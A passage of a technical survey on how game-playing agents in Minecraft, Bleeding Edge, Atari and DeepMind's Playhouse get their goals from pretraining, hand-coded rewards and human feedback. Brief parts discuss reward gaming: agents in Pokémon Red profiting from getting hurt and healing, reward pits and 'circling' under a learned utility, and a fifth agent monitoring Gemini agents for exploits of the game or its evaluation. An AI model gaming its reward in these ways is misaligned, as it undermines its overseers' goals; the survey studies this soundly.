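Two details weaken that conclusion. The agent without the KL term trained with a learning rate about a seventh of the usual one, the best of five that the researchers tried. At the usual rate, it did not even learn to collect logs. The researchers suspect that the KL term also prevents large, damaging updates early in training, so the stall may not be due to forgetting alone. Putting the agent at a furnace with iron ore before and after training would have tested for forgetting directly. Also, the agent with a random start had an entropy bonus in place of the KL term, so its failure reflects both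 its lack of skill and the lack of a human example to return to.

This is compatible with Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL term had no more effect than early stopping. Their KL term was meant to stop a policy from exploiting a flawed reward model, while VPT's preserved skills that a hand-coded reward had not yet reinforced.

### Diamonds without human data

DreamerV3 found diamonds without any human recordings. Its world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, generates imagined sequences of about fifteen steps, and the policy trains on those. Another network, the critic, estimates the reward that would come after them.

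Hafner and colleagues trained ten DreamerV3 agents for 100 million steps each, or about 1,400 hours of play. VPT's reinforcement learning took about 230,000 hours. Every agent found at least one diamond during training, but even at the end they found one in only 0.4% of episodes.

Besides the points for its twelve milestones, the agent gained 0.01 for each heart of health restored and lost 0.01 for each heart lost. Because the gain and the loss were equal, the agent could not profit from getting hurt and healing the way the agents in Pokémon Red did. Hafner and colleagues did not test whether the health terms helped.

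DreamerV3 earned an average of 9.1 points per episode. Three standard algorithms trained on the same task averaged 7.1, 6.3 and 5.1, and none of them ever found a diamond. All four had the same reward and no human data, so the choice of algorithm determined whether an agent reached the goal.

DreamerV3's success is consistent with the failure of the VPT agent trained without pretraining, because DreamerV3 had simpler controls. That VPT agent never learned to collect logs reliably, which requires holding down a button for three seconds. Hafner and colleagues made blocks easier to break because a policy that picks actions at random rarely holds a key for that long. DreamerV3 also received a count of everything it was carrying and a record of the most it had held of each item, which shows the milestones it has reached, while VPT received only the image on the screen.

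Human recordings are therefore not necessary for finding diamonds when the controls are simple. DreamerV3's experiments do not show whether it could have found a diamond with a mouse and keyboard.

A test on fourteen other tasks suggests that prediction is useful no matter whose play the model learns from. The researchers stopped DreamerV3's internal representation from learning either from rewards or from reconstructing what the agent saw. DreamerV3 depended mostly on reconstruction, which uses no rewards, so they suggested that future versions could pretrain on recordings.

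### Training inside a learned model of the game

Dreamer 4 does this. It learned from 2,541 hours of the VPT contractors' recordings and never touched the game during training. Hafner and colleagues trained it in three stages:

1. A world model with 2 billion parameters learns to predict the next frames of video from earlier frames and the player's actions.
2. The same network learns to predict which action a person would take for a given task, and when the task's reward would arrive.
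3. The policy practises inside the world model. It starts from a recorded moment, the world model generates what happens next, and reinforcement learning strengthens the actions that lead to more predicted reward than expected.

Each of the twenty tasks, such as mining a log or crafting a furnace, has a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. These rewards are hand-coded, but a network has to predict them because no game code runs inside the world model to detect that an item has been made.

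The researchers tested the agents on 1,000 hour-long episodes in the real game, with mouse and keyboard. They tested the policy both before and after the third stage, so the results separate the contribution of pretraining from that of reinforcement learning.

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, cloned again on early-game video, no reinforcement learning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
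| Cloning from a random start | 53.8% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Cloning from Gemma 3, a general vision-language model | 76.7% | 11.2% | 0% |
| Cloning from the world model | 89.4% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Cloning from the world model, then reinforcement learning | 90.1% | 29.0% | 0.7% |

Pretraining on video prediction raised the success rate for iron pickaxes from 0.6% to 16.9%, before the agent had trained on any reward. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 29.0%. Reinforcement learning barely changed the results for stone pickaxes, which the clone could already make. The agent obtained diamonds only after reinforcement learning, and in only seven episodes (0.7%). The clone trained from a random start learned only from clips in which a player completed one of the tasks, while the world model learned from all the recordings, so part of the first gain may come from the extra data.

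The agent also had human help during the tests, when a program told it which task to do next from a written list of 25 steps, beginning with ten logs and twenty planks. Without task instructions, the clone built on the world model made an iron pickaxe in 0.1% of episodes, compared with 16.9% with them. The list mattered about as much as the pretraining did, and it is neither a reward nor something the agent learned from play.

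Dreamer 4 also has a KL term, but with the policies in the opposite order, KL(π, π₀). In the furnace example, the penalty for cutting the chance of smelting from 5% to 0.05% is now only 0.05, and the penalty for dropping it altogether is hardly larger. The reversed term mainly penalises actions that the original policy would almost never take. Hafner and colleagues chose it to keep the policy within reasonable behaviour. This probably matters more inside a learned world, where a strange action can lead to a situation the model predicts badly. When a person played inside Dreamer 4's world model, 14 of 16 tasks worked as they would in Minecraft, but items in the inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

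VPT and Dreamer 4 both show that this kind of pretraining needs little labelled play. VPT's clones stopped improving once the inverse dynamics model had about 100 hours of recorded key presses. Dreamer 4 had 2,541 hours of video, and with the actions for only 100 of those hours it achieved at least 85% of the improvement in prediction that it got with the actions for all of them. The models learned mostly from the video itself, and the labels mainly helped them connect what they had learned to key presses.

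### How the strongest agents of 2026 get their goals

Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) report the most advanced Minecraft result of 2026 in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*. They placed four copies of a general-purpose coding agent in a new world and gave them a one-paragraph instruction to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, by any means within the rules of survival mode. The agents received no reward and no training specific to the game. They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, having died 605 times.

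A reward given only for defeating the dragon would be far too sparse, since the agents would receive nothing for the first 27 hours. They could still work towards that goal because Gemini had already learned a great deal about Minecraft from its training data. These agents worked out the order of the steps themselves, whereas VPT's programmers had to put it into a table of rewards. The agents' general instructions were to pursue the objective rather than exploit flaws in the game or its evaluation, and a fifth agent that watched for such exploits reported none.

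The result comes from one run on Easy difficulty. Unlike human players, the agents wrote short programs for Mineflayer, a code library that controls a player and reports the surrounding blocks, including those behind solid rock. A single Claude Opus 5 agent also killed the dragon in September 2026, on Normal difficulty, using 37 high-level Minecraft tools.

Agents reach diamonds much more often when the game's data lets them see through rock. *EviCraft* (2026) used milestones to grade language-model agents with and without access to this data about their surroundings. The smaller models reached a diamond in 76% to 94% of runs with the data and in 32% to 40% when they had only what they could perceive. The stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro reached one in 72% of runs without the data. These rates are far above Dreamer 4's 0.7%, but the agents had different controls and a different kind of pretraining,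 so the gap is little evidence of whether text or a coded reward is the better way to give a goal.

Some agents combine a coded reward with text instructions. In *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents*, Tang, Allen and colleagues (2026) trained a controller based on DreamerV3 on each game's coded reward, without human demonstrations. A language model wrote instructions describing stretches of the controller's play, and the controller learned to repeat that play when given the instruction. In use, a vision-language model follows the game and sends the controller instructions. In all seven test environments, including the Minecraft diamond task, GPT-4o did better by instructing the controller than by choosing every action itself.

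An agent can also take its goal directly from recorded play. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Mirror, which uses no reward and plays with the ordinary mouse and keyboard. A video model trained on 2,946 hours of Minecraft generates the frames that would follow if an expert were playing. A second network, similar to VPT's inverse dynamics model, chooses actions to produce those frames. This network starts with no skill and learns from its own attempts, since even a failed attempt shows which action led to which change on the screen.

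Baker and colleagues had avoided training the inverse dynamics model this way because it cannot learn which actions smelt iron until the agent has smelted some. Mirror gets around this problem by adding random noise to its actions. If it fails to break a block, the video model keeps generating a frame in which the block breaks, and the agent keeps trying until the noise produces the right action. The network then learns that action for future episodes. An agent exploring at random would first have to find by chance the whole sequence of actions leading up to the block.

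Mirror was the first agent to make an iron pickaxe without rewards or recordings of expert actions. Another version of Mirror, which learned from recorded actions and did not practise in the game, found diamonds nearly eight times as often as Dreamer 4. Removing the reward may not explain the improvement, because the two agents' models also differ in size and training. Mirror's video model has 14 billion parameters and builds on NVIDIA's Cosmos3 video model, while Dreamer 4's world model has 2 billion and learned only from Minecraft recordings.

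## How much feedback does a pretrained agent need?

VPT and Dreamer 4 used hand-coded rewards after pretraining. With a learned reward model instead, pretraining might also reduce the number of labels people have to give. The Atari agents of Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 labels per game, the first 500 on clips of an untrained policy. A pretrained agent does something worth judging from the start. DeepMind (2022) reports that without an initial phase of imitation, its Playhouse agents acted at random and people could hardly interact with them.

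The most detailed test of how many labels a pretrained agent needs is *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, in which Microsoft researchers applied the method used to train chatbots to Bleeding Edge, an Xbox game for two teams of four. The figures below come from the original June 2024 version. A December 2025 revision turned the study into a position paper, with the experiment as its proof of concept.

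Each match of Bleeding Edge begins on a small island, where players start at one of four nearby points and run to one of three launch pads. The pads throw them onto different parts of the main island. The researchers wanted an agent that always ran to one particular pad, which takes about ten seconds.

### Reaching any launch pad

The policy is a network with 103 million parameters. It receives the last 32 frames, about three seconds of play, and outputs settings for 12 buttons and two joysticks. The researchers first trained it by behavioural cloning on 9,875 hours of play from 8,788 matches.

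In 1,000 test episodes, this clone reached a pad 56% of the time, most often the middle one, which human players also favour. A random policy never reached one. The clone probably fell short partly because the tests differed from the recordings. The recordings covered thirteen characters, while the tests used only one, Ninja, and started the agent with no earlier frames in its memory.

The researchers then cloned the agent again on 300 successful runs by Ninja, 100 to each pad. It now reached a pad in 89% of episodes and divided its runs more evenly among the three pads.

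To measure the effect of the 9,875 hours, they trained another policy of the same size on the 300 runs alone. It failed to reach any pad about 20% of the time, compared with about 10% for the pretrained agent. Fewer than 10% of its runs ended at the left pad, compared with over 30% of the pretrained agent's. Pretraining therefore reduces the work of labelling, because a person who wanted to see ten runs to the left pad would have to watch only about 33 runs by the pretrained agent, but more than 100 by the other policy.

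The pretrained agent also recovered better from mistakes. On the project's web page, *Aligning Agents like LLMs*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues show it missing a pad, hitting the wall behind the pad and turning back. The other policy kept running into the wall. None of the 300 runs contained a miss, so the pretrained agent must have learned from the wider recordings how to recover.

### A hundred comparisons from fifteen runs

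The agent still had no reason to favour one pad. The researchers recorded 2,400 of its runs, using 1,000 to train reward models and 1,400 to test them. A program supplied synthetic labels by ranking runs to the chosen pad first, runs to the other pads second, and runs that reached no pad last. Within each group, it preferred shorter runs.

The program compared every run with every other, so M runs gave up to M(M − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 105 for 15 runs and 499,500 for 1,000. These totals exaggerate the amount of feedback, because all the comparisons follow from a single ranking. A person sorting efficiently could rank 15 runs by answering a little over 40 questions, and 1,000 runs by answering about 8,500.

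The researchers fitted the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss. With about 100 comparisons, it correctly predicted over 90% of the preferences between new runs, and with 500,000 it predicted almost all of them. The researchers estimated that a person could make 100 comparisons in under an hour, which is plausible because watching two ten-second runs for each takes about 33 minutes.

Judging runs in groups could save more time. If a person rates five runs together and gives each a different rating, the ratings yield ten comparisons, or two per run watched, compared with half a comparison per run when judging separate pairs. The researchers warn that the extra mental effort could lead to more mistakes.

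### Why the agent's own network helps

The researchers froze the pretrained and fine-tuned policy, took the 1,024 numbers its network computes at each step before choosing an action, and trained a small network to turn these into one score for the whole run. The reward model therefore did not have to learn from the labels how to interpret the screen.

A run of 100 frames, each 128 by 128 pixels in colour, contains about 4.9 million numbers. Fifteen runs differ in many ways unrelated to the chosen pad, and a reward model that starts from the pixels could use any of these differences to fit the labels. The policy's network has already learned to extract features that help predict a player's next action, probably including where the character is, which way it is facing and which pad it is approaching. A reward model that starts from these features only has to learn from the labels which of them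 matter.

To test this explanation, the researchers replaced the policy's network with a random projection, which used fixed random weights to turn each frame into 512 numbers. Reward models built on the random projection were less accurate at every number of comparisons, and their accuracy varied widely.

For the right pad, more labels reduced the reward models' accuracy to about 20%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers suspect that these models had learned to prefer short runs from one starting point, where 84% of the successful runs to the right pad began. That would resemble the reward confusion that Tien and colleagues found in robot tasks. But the researchers' explanation seems incomplete, because the test runs came from the same agent as the training runs, so the same shortcut should have worked on them too.

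Some of the advantage may also come from the network's design or the fine-tuning, rather than from pretraining on 9,875 hours of play. The policy's network combines up to 32 frames at each step and had been fine-tuned on the 300 runs to the pads, while the random projection handles one frame at a time. A randomly initialised network of the same design would have been a closer comparison.

### Training towards the left pad

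The researchers next trained the agent on the reward model with REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning algorithms. After each run, the reward model gives the whole run a score R, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to reduce

loss = −R × Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₋₁, …)

where the sum covers all the actions in the run. Lowering this loss makes those actions more likely, and a run with a score of 0.9 has three times the weight of a run with 0.3. The algorithm does not try to work out which action deserved the credit. As in the Atari experiments, the learned rewards needed normalising, so the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 for the worst training run to 1 for the best. They describe this step as crucial but often overlooked.

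Training took 9,600 episodes, about a day of real-time play, with a policy update after every 16 episodes. A KL term was unnecessary, probably because training changed only the last part of the network.

Every reward model, including those fitted to only 100 comparisons, made the agent run consistently to the left pad. More accurate reward models generally produced better agents, though this was not always true in Tien and colleagues' robot tasks.

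Most agents needed nearly the whole day to get there. To speed this up, the researchers added a stage they call preference fine-tuning. Before reinforcement learning began, they used the reward model to score the runs it had trained on, then trained the agent to imitate the top 20%, which is 200 runs out of 1,000 but only three out of fifteen. This stage improved the results for every reward model and required no new labels.

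### Why the right pad was harder

Without preference fine-tuning, the agent reached the right pad in only about 40% of episodes after a day of training, though running there looks equally difficult.

The cause was the agent's behaviour before it received any reward. Its runs to the left pad had started fairly evenly from all four starting points, but only 1% of its runs to the right pad had started from the two right-hand points. Half of all episodes started from those two points, and in these the agent almost never produced a run to the right pad that the reward model could reinforce. An agent that always succeeded from the left-hand points and never from the right-hand ones would reach the right pad 50% of the time, so a plateau near 40% fits this explanation.

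The original clone had shown more variety. When the researchers skipped the 300-run stage and trained this clone on the same reward models, its results for the two pads were more alike, but it learned more slowly and ended with a lower success rate. Cloning on the 300 runs had made the agent more reliable and its runs easier to label, but it had also removed behaviour that reinforcement learning later needed. VPT had a related problem with smelting.

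Preference fine-tuning solved the problem within the same training time, and the final agents reached their chosen pad in nearly every episode. How it did so is less clear. If only 1% of the successful runs to the right pad began on the right, the 200 top-ranked runs could have included only a few that started there. The agent may instead have learned a general tendency to head for that pad, which sometimes carried over to the other starting points, where reinforcement learning could strengthen it.

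The researchers also trained policies that had learned only from the 300 runs, each with its own reward model fitted to 500,000 comparisons. The pretrained agent did much better on the left pad than one of these policies of the same size, but worse on the right pad. These results varied a lot, and the researchers treat them as indications of a trend.

### How far the result goes

A hundred comparisons is a small number, but the goal was also unusually simple. The program that made the labels could already tell which pad the agent had reached, so a programmer could have used the same rule as a hand-coded reward, based on the character's position, which the game tracks. The study includes no agent trained on such a reward from the same starting policy, so it does not show whether learning the reward reduced performance. A hand-coded reward would probably have had the same trouble with the right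 pad, because the agent would still have had no successful runs from the right-hand starting points.

The agent had also received guidance before the comparisons began. Someone selected 300 successful runs and sorted them by pad, and 100 of them showed exactly the desired behaviour. Cloning only those 100 runs might have achieved much of the final result without a reward model. The researchers had these clean demonstrations even though they chose the task to represent cases where such demonstrations are hard to collect.

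The synthetic labels were also free of mistakes and contradictions. They reflected differences of a fraction of a second between runs, which a person watching video could not reliably detect. The researchers acknowledge that feedback from a real game designer may be noisier. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues compared synthetic labels with crowdsourced human labels on three simulated-robot tasks: standing, walking and running. They found synthetic labels a good substitute in some circumstances. Policies trained on the two kinds of label could perform about equally well even when the labels did not agree closely, so noise alone may not cancel the reduction in feedback needed.

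It is harder to predict how many more labels a complex goal, such as supporting teammates throughout a match, would need. A person would have to watch longer runs, and the differences between them would be harder to see than which pad the character reached.

### Changing the style of a skilled agent

A game studio may already have an agent that plays well but not in the way the studio wants. *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) starts from an agent trained on the game's own reward and tries to make it play in the style of a particular group of players. The method, ALIGN-GAP, needs ten episodes of that group's play and no comparisons by people.

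This method fits a reward model to pairs of clips, one from the target players and one from the agent, and always marks the players' clip as better. Ibarz and colleagues made their automatic labels the same way. Nobody has to say what is good about the players' play, but the reward model learns whatever distinguishes them from the agent, including the players' weaknesses.

Training the agent directly on this reward model often destroyed its skill. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the sudden change of goal and made two corrections. The first subtracts a baseline from the learned reward:

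R_calibrated = R(τ) − R(τ′)

Here τ is a stretch of the agent's current play, and τ′ contains the same situations with the actions the original agent would have chosen. If the reward model scores both at 3, the agent gets no reward, because it already behaved that way before the new training. If τ scores 3 and τ′ scores 1, the agent gets a reward of 2.

The second correction replaces the game's reward gradually:

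R_total = (1 − α) × R_game + α × R_calibrated

The weight α rises from 0 to 1 over a million steps, so the agent begins with the reward it was pretrained on and ends with only the learned one. VPT's shrinking KL term served a similar purpose.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 21 tasks, twelve with simulated robots and nine in Atari games. The main measure was how close the agent's game score came to the target players' score. The table shows rounded scores for five of the tasks.

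| Task | Original agent | Target players | Trained on the reward model alone | ALIGN-GAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, style C | 103 | 105 | 0 | 104 |
| Walker2d, style C | 112 | 117 | 42 | 115 |
| Pac-Man, style A | 2,252 | 148 | 658 | 282 |
| Alien, style A | 3,069 | 460 | 638 | 516 |
| Space Invaders, style B | 656 | 431 | 491 | 527 |

In the first two tasks, the target players scored about as well as the original agent, but the agent lost most or all of its score when trained on the reward model alone. In the Atari games, the target players scored lower than the agent, so the agent had to lower its score to match them. ALIGN-GAP came closest to the target score in 17 of the 21 tasks.

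Liu and colleagues note that two players can reach the same score in different ways. For the robots, they could also compare styles, because each target style came from a known set of reward weights. ALIGN-GAP ranked first of nine agents on style in ten of the twelve tasks. Changing the reward gradually mattered more than the baseline. Without the gradual change, the method ranked between third and eighth, while the version without the baseline came first in two tasks. People's rankings agreed closely with those based on the weights, with a correlation of 0.87.

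Starting from a skilled agent also helped. An agent that learned from scratch, using the reward model and the same ten episodes, ended further from the target score than ALIGN-GAP did in ten of the twelve robot tasks. Both used six million steps in total.

These numbers are much weaker evidence about human style than they appear, because the "human" players were mostly programs. In the robot tasks, the players were agents trained on reweighted versions of the standard reward. For Atari, an algorithm sorted a public collection of recorded play by DQN agents into three groups per game. In Space Invaders, one group concentrated on the second and fourth columns of invaders and another on the left side of the screen. The retrained agents left behind similar patterns of invaders. Real players would probably be less consistent, so ten episodes might show too little of their style.

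### Styles in commercial games

A programmer can also write a reward for each style. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, did this at Sony for the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and for combat in the adventure game Horizon Forbidden West. The agent's reward is

r = r_task + θ₁r₁ + θ₂r₂ + …

where each r after the first is a hand-coded reward for one style, such as using a certain weapon, and each θ sets its strength. The policy receives the θ values as an input and trains on many different settings, so a user can change the style after training. ALIGN-GAP needs a new reward model and another million steps for each style.

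The Horizon agent learned 18 style rewards in this way. In Gran Turismo, one style reward penalises tyre wear, and giving it a negative weight made the car drift through corners. No labels were needed, but a programmer had to be able to compute each style from the game. A style that people recognise but cannot define would still require recordings or judgements.

Other work in commercial games uses people's judgement without fitting a reward model to preference labels. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write reward code from text instructions, and a vision-language model and human feedback to guide the search for a good reward function. Its agents were competitive with GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racing agent.

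*Scouting By Reward* (2026) used recordings of five professional Counter-Strike 2 players to fit a style reward model for each player. The researchers compared the models' scores for 150 new clips with ratings by a professional coaching team. They used the models to judge players, not to train an agent.

No 2026 study appears to have trained an agent in a commercial game on human preference labels. According to *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers have not yet explored whether demonstrations, comparisons or reward shaping would work best for game designers.

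## Which reward does better when people judge the result?

A game score can't measure whether an agent has fulfilled a request such as "bring food to the table so that we can eat", so people have to watch the agent and decide whether it did what they wanted. In DeepMind's Playhouse study, people judged agents trained on either a reward model or scripted task rewards, which makes it the closest thing to a direct comparison. The BASALT contests in Minecraft also used human judges but let entrants choose the training method.

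### Marking moments within one episode

In the Playhouse, one player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, responds. Each five-minute episode has a new arrangement of rooms, furniture and toys. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) describes the starting agent, a solver that DeepMind trained by imitation on almost three years of play between pairs of people. It succeeded in 75% of its interactions with people who were not trying to make it fail.

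Comparing clips, as Christiano and colleagues did for Atari, is difficult here because two episodes may differ in the house, the request and the conversation. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likens judging between them to comparing apples with oranges. Starting both episodes identically would help only briefly, since long interactions soon diverge. The researchers therefore asked raters to judge moments within a single episode.

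Raters scrolled through a recording from the solver's point of view and marked moments of progress and regress. For the instruction to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, their guide counted actions such as picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf as progress. It counted actions such as picking up another object, wandering into a different room and knocking things over as regress. Raters also marked each thing the solver said, so a relevant question such as "the white or the red one?" earned a positive mark. They made about 14 marks per episode.

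Some recordings showed two people playing together, and others showed a person playing with the agent. In a third kind of recording, a second person watched the agent and took over when it was failing, so the same episode contained both a mistake and its correction.

### Turning marks into a reward

The reward model outputs a utility U(xₜ), where xₜ is everything the solver has seen and heard up to step t. Training compares the utility U₁ at one moment with the utility U₂ at a later moment in the same episode. The loss depends on the marks between those two moments.

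| Marks between the two moments | Loss |
|---|---|
| Only positive | −log σ(U₂ − U₁) |
| Only negative | −log σ(U₁ − U₂) |
| None | C × (U₂ − U₁)² |
| Both kinds | Pair not used |

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and C is a constant. The first two rows apply the Bradley-Terry formula to two moments instead of two clips, so the researchers call the method inter-temporal Bradley-Terry. The third row keeps the utility steady while nothing worth marking happens.

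The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

rₜ = U(xₜ₊₁) − U(xₜ)

Over an episode of T steps, the intermediate utilities cancel, as in potential-based shaping:

r₀ + r₁ + … + r_T₋₁ = U(x_T) − U(x₀)

An agent is rewarded for reaching a good position but gets no further reward for waiting there if the utility stays constant, which removes the simplest kind of reward pit.

Circling is harder to rule out because the model computes utility from the whole history, using a memory network. Suppose utility depended only on the present scene, and was 0 when the duck is on the floor and 1 when the solver holds it. Picking the duck up would earn 1 and dropping it would lose 1, so repeating the two would gain nothing. But because the history grows with each step, the utility can be different after a pick-up and a drop even if the room looks the same as before. It might go from 0 to 1, down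 to 0.4, up to 1.4 and down to 0.8, for a gain of 0.4 per cycle.

The loss does not prevent this circling. It skips pairs of moments with both kinds of mark between them, so no training pair compares the scene before the pick-up with the scene after the drop. The marks require the utility to rise at the pick-up and fall at the drop, but they don't require the two changes to be equal. Reading the history could help the model learn that picking up the same duck for the fourth time is not progress. The study does not report any circling.

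Discounting changes the sum as well. The agent used γ = 0.96, and in an endless episode its discounted return would be

−U(x₀) + 0.04 × [U(x₁) + 0.96 U(x₂) + 0.96² U(x₃) + …]

This is a weighted average of the later utilities, minus the starting utility. If the utility depended only on the scene, holding the duck would still score higher than repeatedly dropping it, because each drop would lower the average. The weights shrink so quickly that half of the total falls on the first 17 steps, which take about four and a half seconds at the cloned agent's rate of 3.75 decisions a second.

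The researchers also warn that the marks could make the agent short-sighted, because raters may find immediate progress easier to judge than long-term consequences. For example, if the shelf is full, the solver has to remove a toy before it can put the duck there. Raters usually mark picking up the wrong object as regress, so an agent trained on their marks may be slow to clear the shelf.

The team also trained agents with a network that predicted the marks directly and gave a reward of 1 for a predicted positive mark and −1 for a predicted negative one. These agents did better than the clone but significantly worse than agents trained on changes in utility.

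### Results on scripted tasks and with people

For reinforcement learning, the researchers recreated the starting layout of a recorded episode and replayed the setter's words and movements while the agent acted freely. The replayed setter could not answer questions, so the agent could not learn much about conversation. The researchers also tried replacing the recording with a second agent trained to imitate setters. Solvers trained with this agent did as well with people as those trained with recordings, but worse on a set of difficult requests.

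The first test had six scripted tasks: going to an object, lifting one, placing one beside another, naming a colour, counting, and saying whether something exists. A program generated the instructions and detected success. The agent trained on the reward model did better than the clone on all six, although it had never received their scripted rewards. It even did better than a clone with more than twice as many parameters. A third agent, trained on the scripted rewards, also did well.

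The second test used 162 scenarios from episodes in which setters had tried to think of requests the agent would struggle with. Each agent continued each scenario ten times, and human judges marked every continuation as a success or a failure. The reward-model agent did significantly better than the clone, while the scripted-reward agent scored poorly.

Scores on this kind of test are a reasonable guide to how agents do with people. DeepMind (2022) reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between scenario scores and success in live interaction, and a weaker match between scripted-task scores and live results.

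In the live test, people gave an average of 3.5 instructions per episode and judged whether each interaction succeeded. The reward-model agent succeeded 89% of the time, which is 92% or 93% of the human rate (the paper gives both figures). It also finished faster than the clone. The published live results do not include the scripted-reward agent, so its poor result with human judges comes from the recorded scenarios, which the researchers chose because they were difficult.

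Training on the reward model improved movement more than answers to questions. The largest reported gain was in building towers, where the researchers ran two rounds of training. They collected 55,000 episodes with the clone, trained a reward model and a new agent, then collected another 66,000 episodes with that agent and repeated the training. According to DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022), the success rate rose from 28% for the clone to 57% after the first round and 72% after the second, compared with 61% for people. The second gain supports continuing to collect feedback, because raters could mark the mistakes that the improved agent still made. But the second round also added data, and the researchers did not test how much the extra data alone would have helped.

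### Did the scripted reward fail because it was code?

The scripted-reward agent and the reward-model agent differed in the tasks they practised as well as in the source of their reward. The scripted-reward agent practised six kinds of task with instructions generated from templates, while the reward-model agent practised requests that people had made up. The cloning data alone contained more than 700,000 different instructions. An agent that has practised only six kinds of task may do badly on other requests even if its reward is perfect. The researchers favour this explanation, saying that the scripted-reward agent presumably could not generalise to the variety of human requests.

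A fairer test, which the study did not include, would train a reward model only on human marks from the same six tasks and use it to train another agent from the clone. If human judges also scored this agent poorly, the narrow practice would be the cause. If they scored it well, the human marks must have captured something the scripts missed even on those tasks.

The two explanations are hard to separate. A programmer has to write a new test of success for each kind of request, and the researchers found these tests took considerable effort and broke easily. A single reward model can score attempts at requests nobody planned for, although its scores may be wrong. The range of tasks was therefore narrow partly because the reward was coded by hand. But a coded reward is not necessarily worse for tasks a programmer can specify, and the scripted-reward agent did well on those tasks.

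Each test also favoured the agent whose training reward resembled it. The scripted test used the same six tasks that the scripts rewarded in training, and the human test used people's judgements, the same kind of feedback the reward model learned from. The better evidence for the reward model is that its agent also improved on the scripted tasks, where the test did not favour it. The scripted-reward agent did well only on those tasks.

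The result also depended on more than five million marks from people and on a clone that could already follow many instructions. It shows that a reward model can succeed on open-ended requests at that scale, but not how well one would do on a small team's budget.

### BASALT, a contest without a reward

The BASALT contests of 2021 and 2022 tested what teams could do with much less. The organisers described four Minecraft tasks in a few sentences of English and provided recordings of people doing them, but no reward:

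- find a cave without digging down to one
- build a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it
- build a pen beside a village house and put two animals of the same kind in it
- build a house in the style of a village without harming the village

For each comparison, a judge watched two agents attempt the same task in the same world and chose the better one. The organisers turned these choices into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system from online gaming that estimates skill from match results. They then rescaled the scores for each task, so a score shows how an entry did relative to the other entries and cannot be compared with scores from other years.

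*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes three very different winners. KAIROS came first with an average score of 0.67. Its agent moved between subtasks according to rules written by the team. One network, trained on about 82,000 labelled images, recognised features such as caves, water and animals, and another was trained to walk around by imitating the recordings. People designed most of the remaining behaviour, such as ending the episode when the first network classified the scene as a cave with high confidence. KAIROS won because it scored 2.81 on the waterfall task; its other three scores were close to zero.

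Obsidian came second with a score of 0.61 and used almost no hand-written behaviour. Its method, IQ-Learn, estimates the value of each action from demonstrations, and these values implicitly define both a reward and a policy. The agent also had a memory network, which helped it learn to stay near the waterfall it had made.

The third team, NotYourRL, scored 0.55 and followed Ibarz and colleagues in combining demonstrations with a reward model. It ran out of time to collect human preferences, so a program labelled the clips. The program ranked human play above the agent's play, the agent's play above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on every task, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted an agent trained only by imitation. The labels may have been too crude, because a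 network could predict many of them by recognising human movement without learning anything about waterfalls or houses.

The rules allowed each team ten hours of human feedback during training, but none of the top three used it. Their scores were so close that a second round of judging might have changed their order. All three clearly beat the organisers' behavioural cloning baseline, but even on the cave task they succeeded far less often than people did.

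### Scripts and preference models in 2022

In 2022, 63 teams took part, and they could start from VPT, the policy cloned from online Minecraft video. The scores below come from *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023). The two human players were experts.

| Entry | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First human player | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
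| Second human player | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp, first place | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, second place | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite, third place | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Cloned VPT baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
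| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

GoUp's agent used a retrained VPT model to walk around and other networks to recognise caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops. The team had labelled thousands of images to train these networks. Once the agent found a suitable place, it mostly followed scripts. To build a house, for example, it ran fixed sequences of actions for the pillars, walls and doors.

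UniTeam's agent searched the recordings for the situation most like its own and copied what the player had done next. It searched again when the two situations had drifted too far apart, or after 128 steps. *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024), a later paper on the agent, reports that the agent beat every other learning-based entry on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, the waterfall, voggite did better. The voggite team had improved the cloning baseline by giving rare actions more weight, and had added a few rules by hand. One rule had the agent start climbing down to take its picture after it poured out the water.

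In 2022, KAIROS switched to combining imitation with a reward model, which it fitted to people's choices between videos of the agent using the Bradley-Terry formula. KABasalt also aimed to train on a preference model, but spent much of its effort making VPT compatible with standard reinforcement learning software. Both finished slightly below the cloned baseline, but the contest's advisers gave them research prizes.

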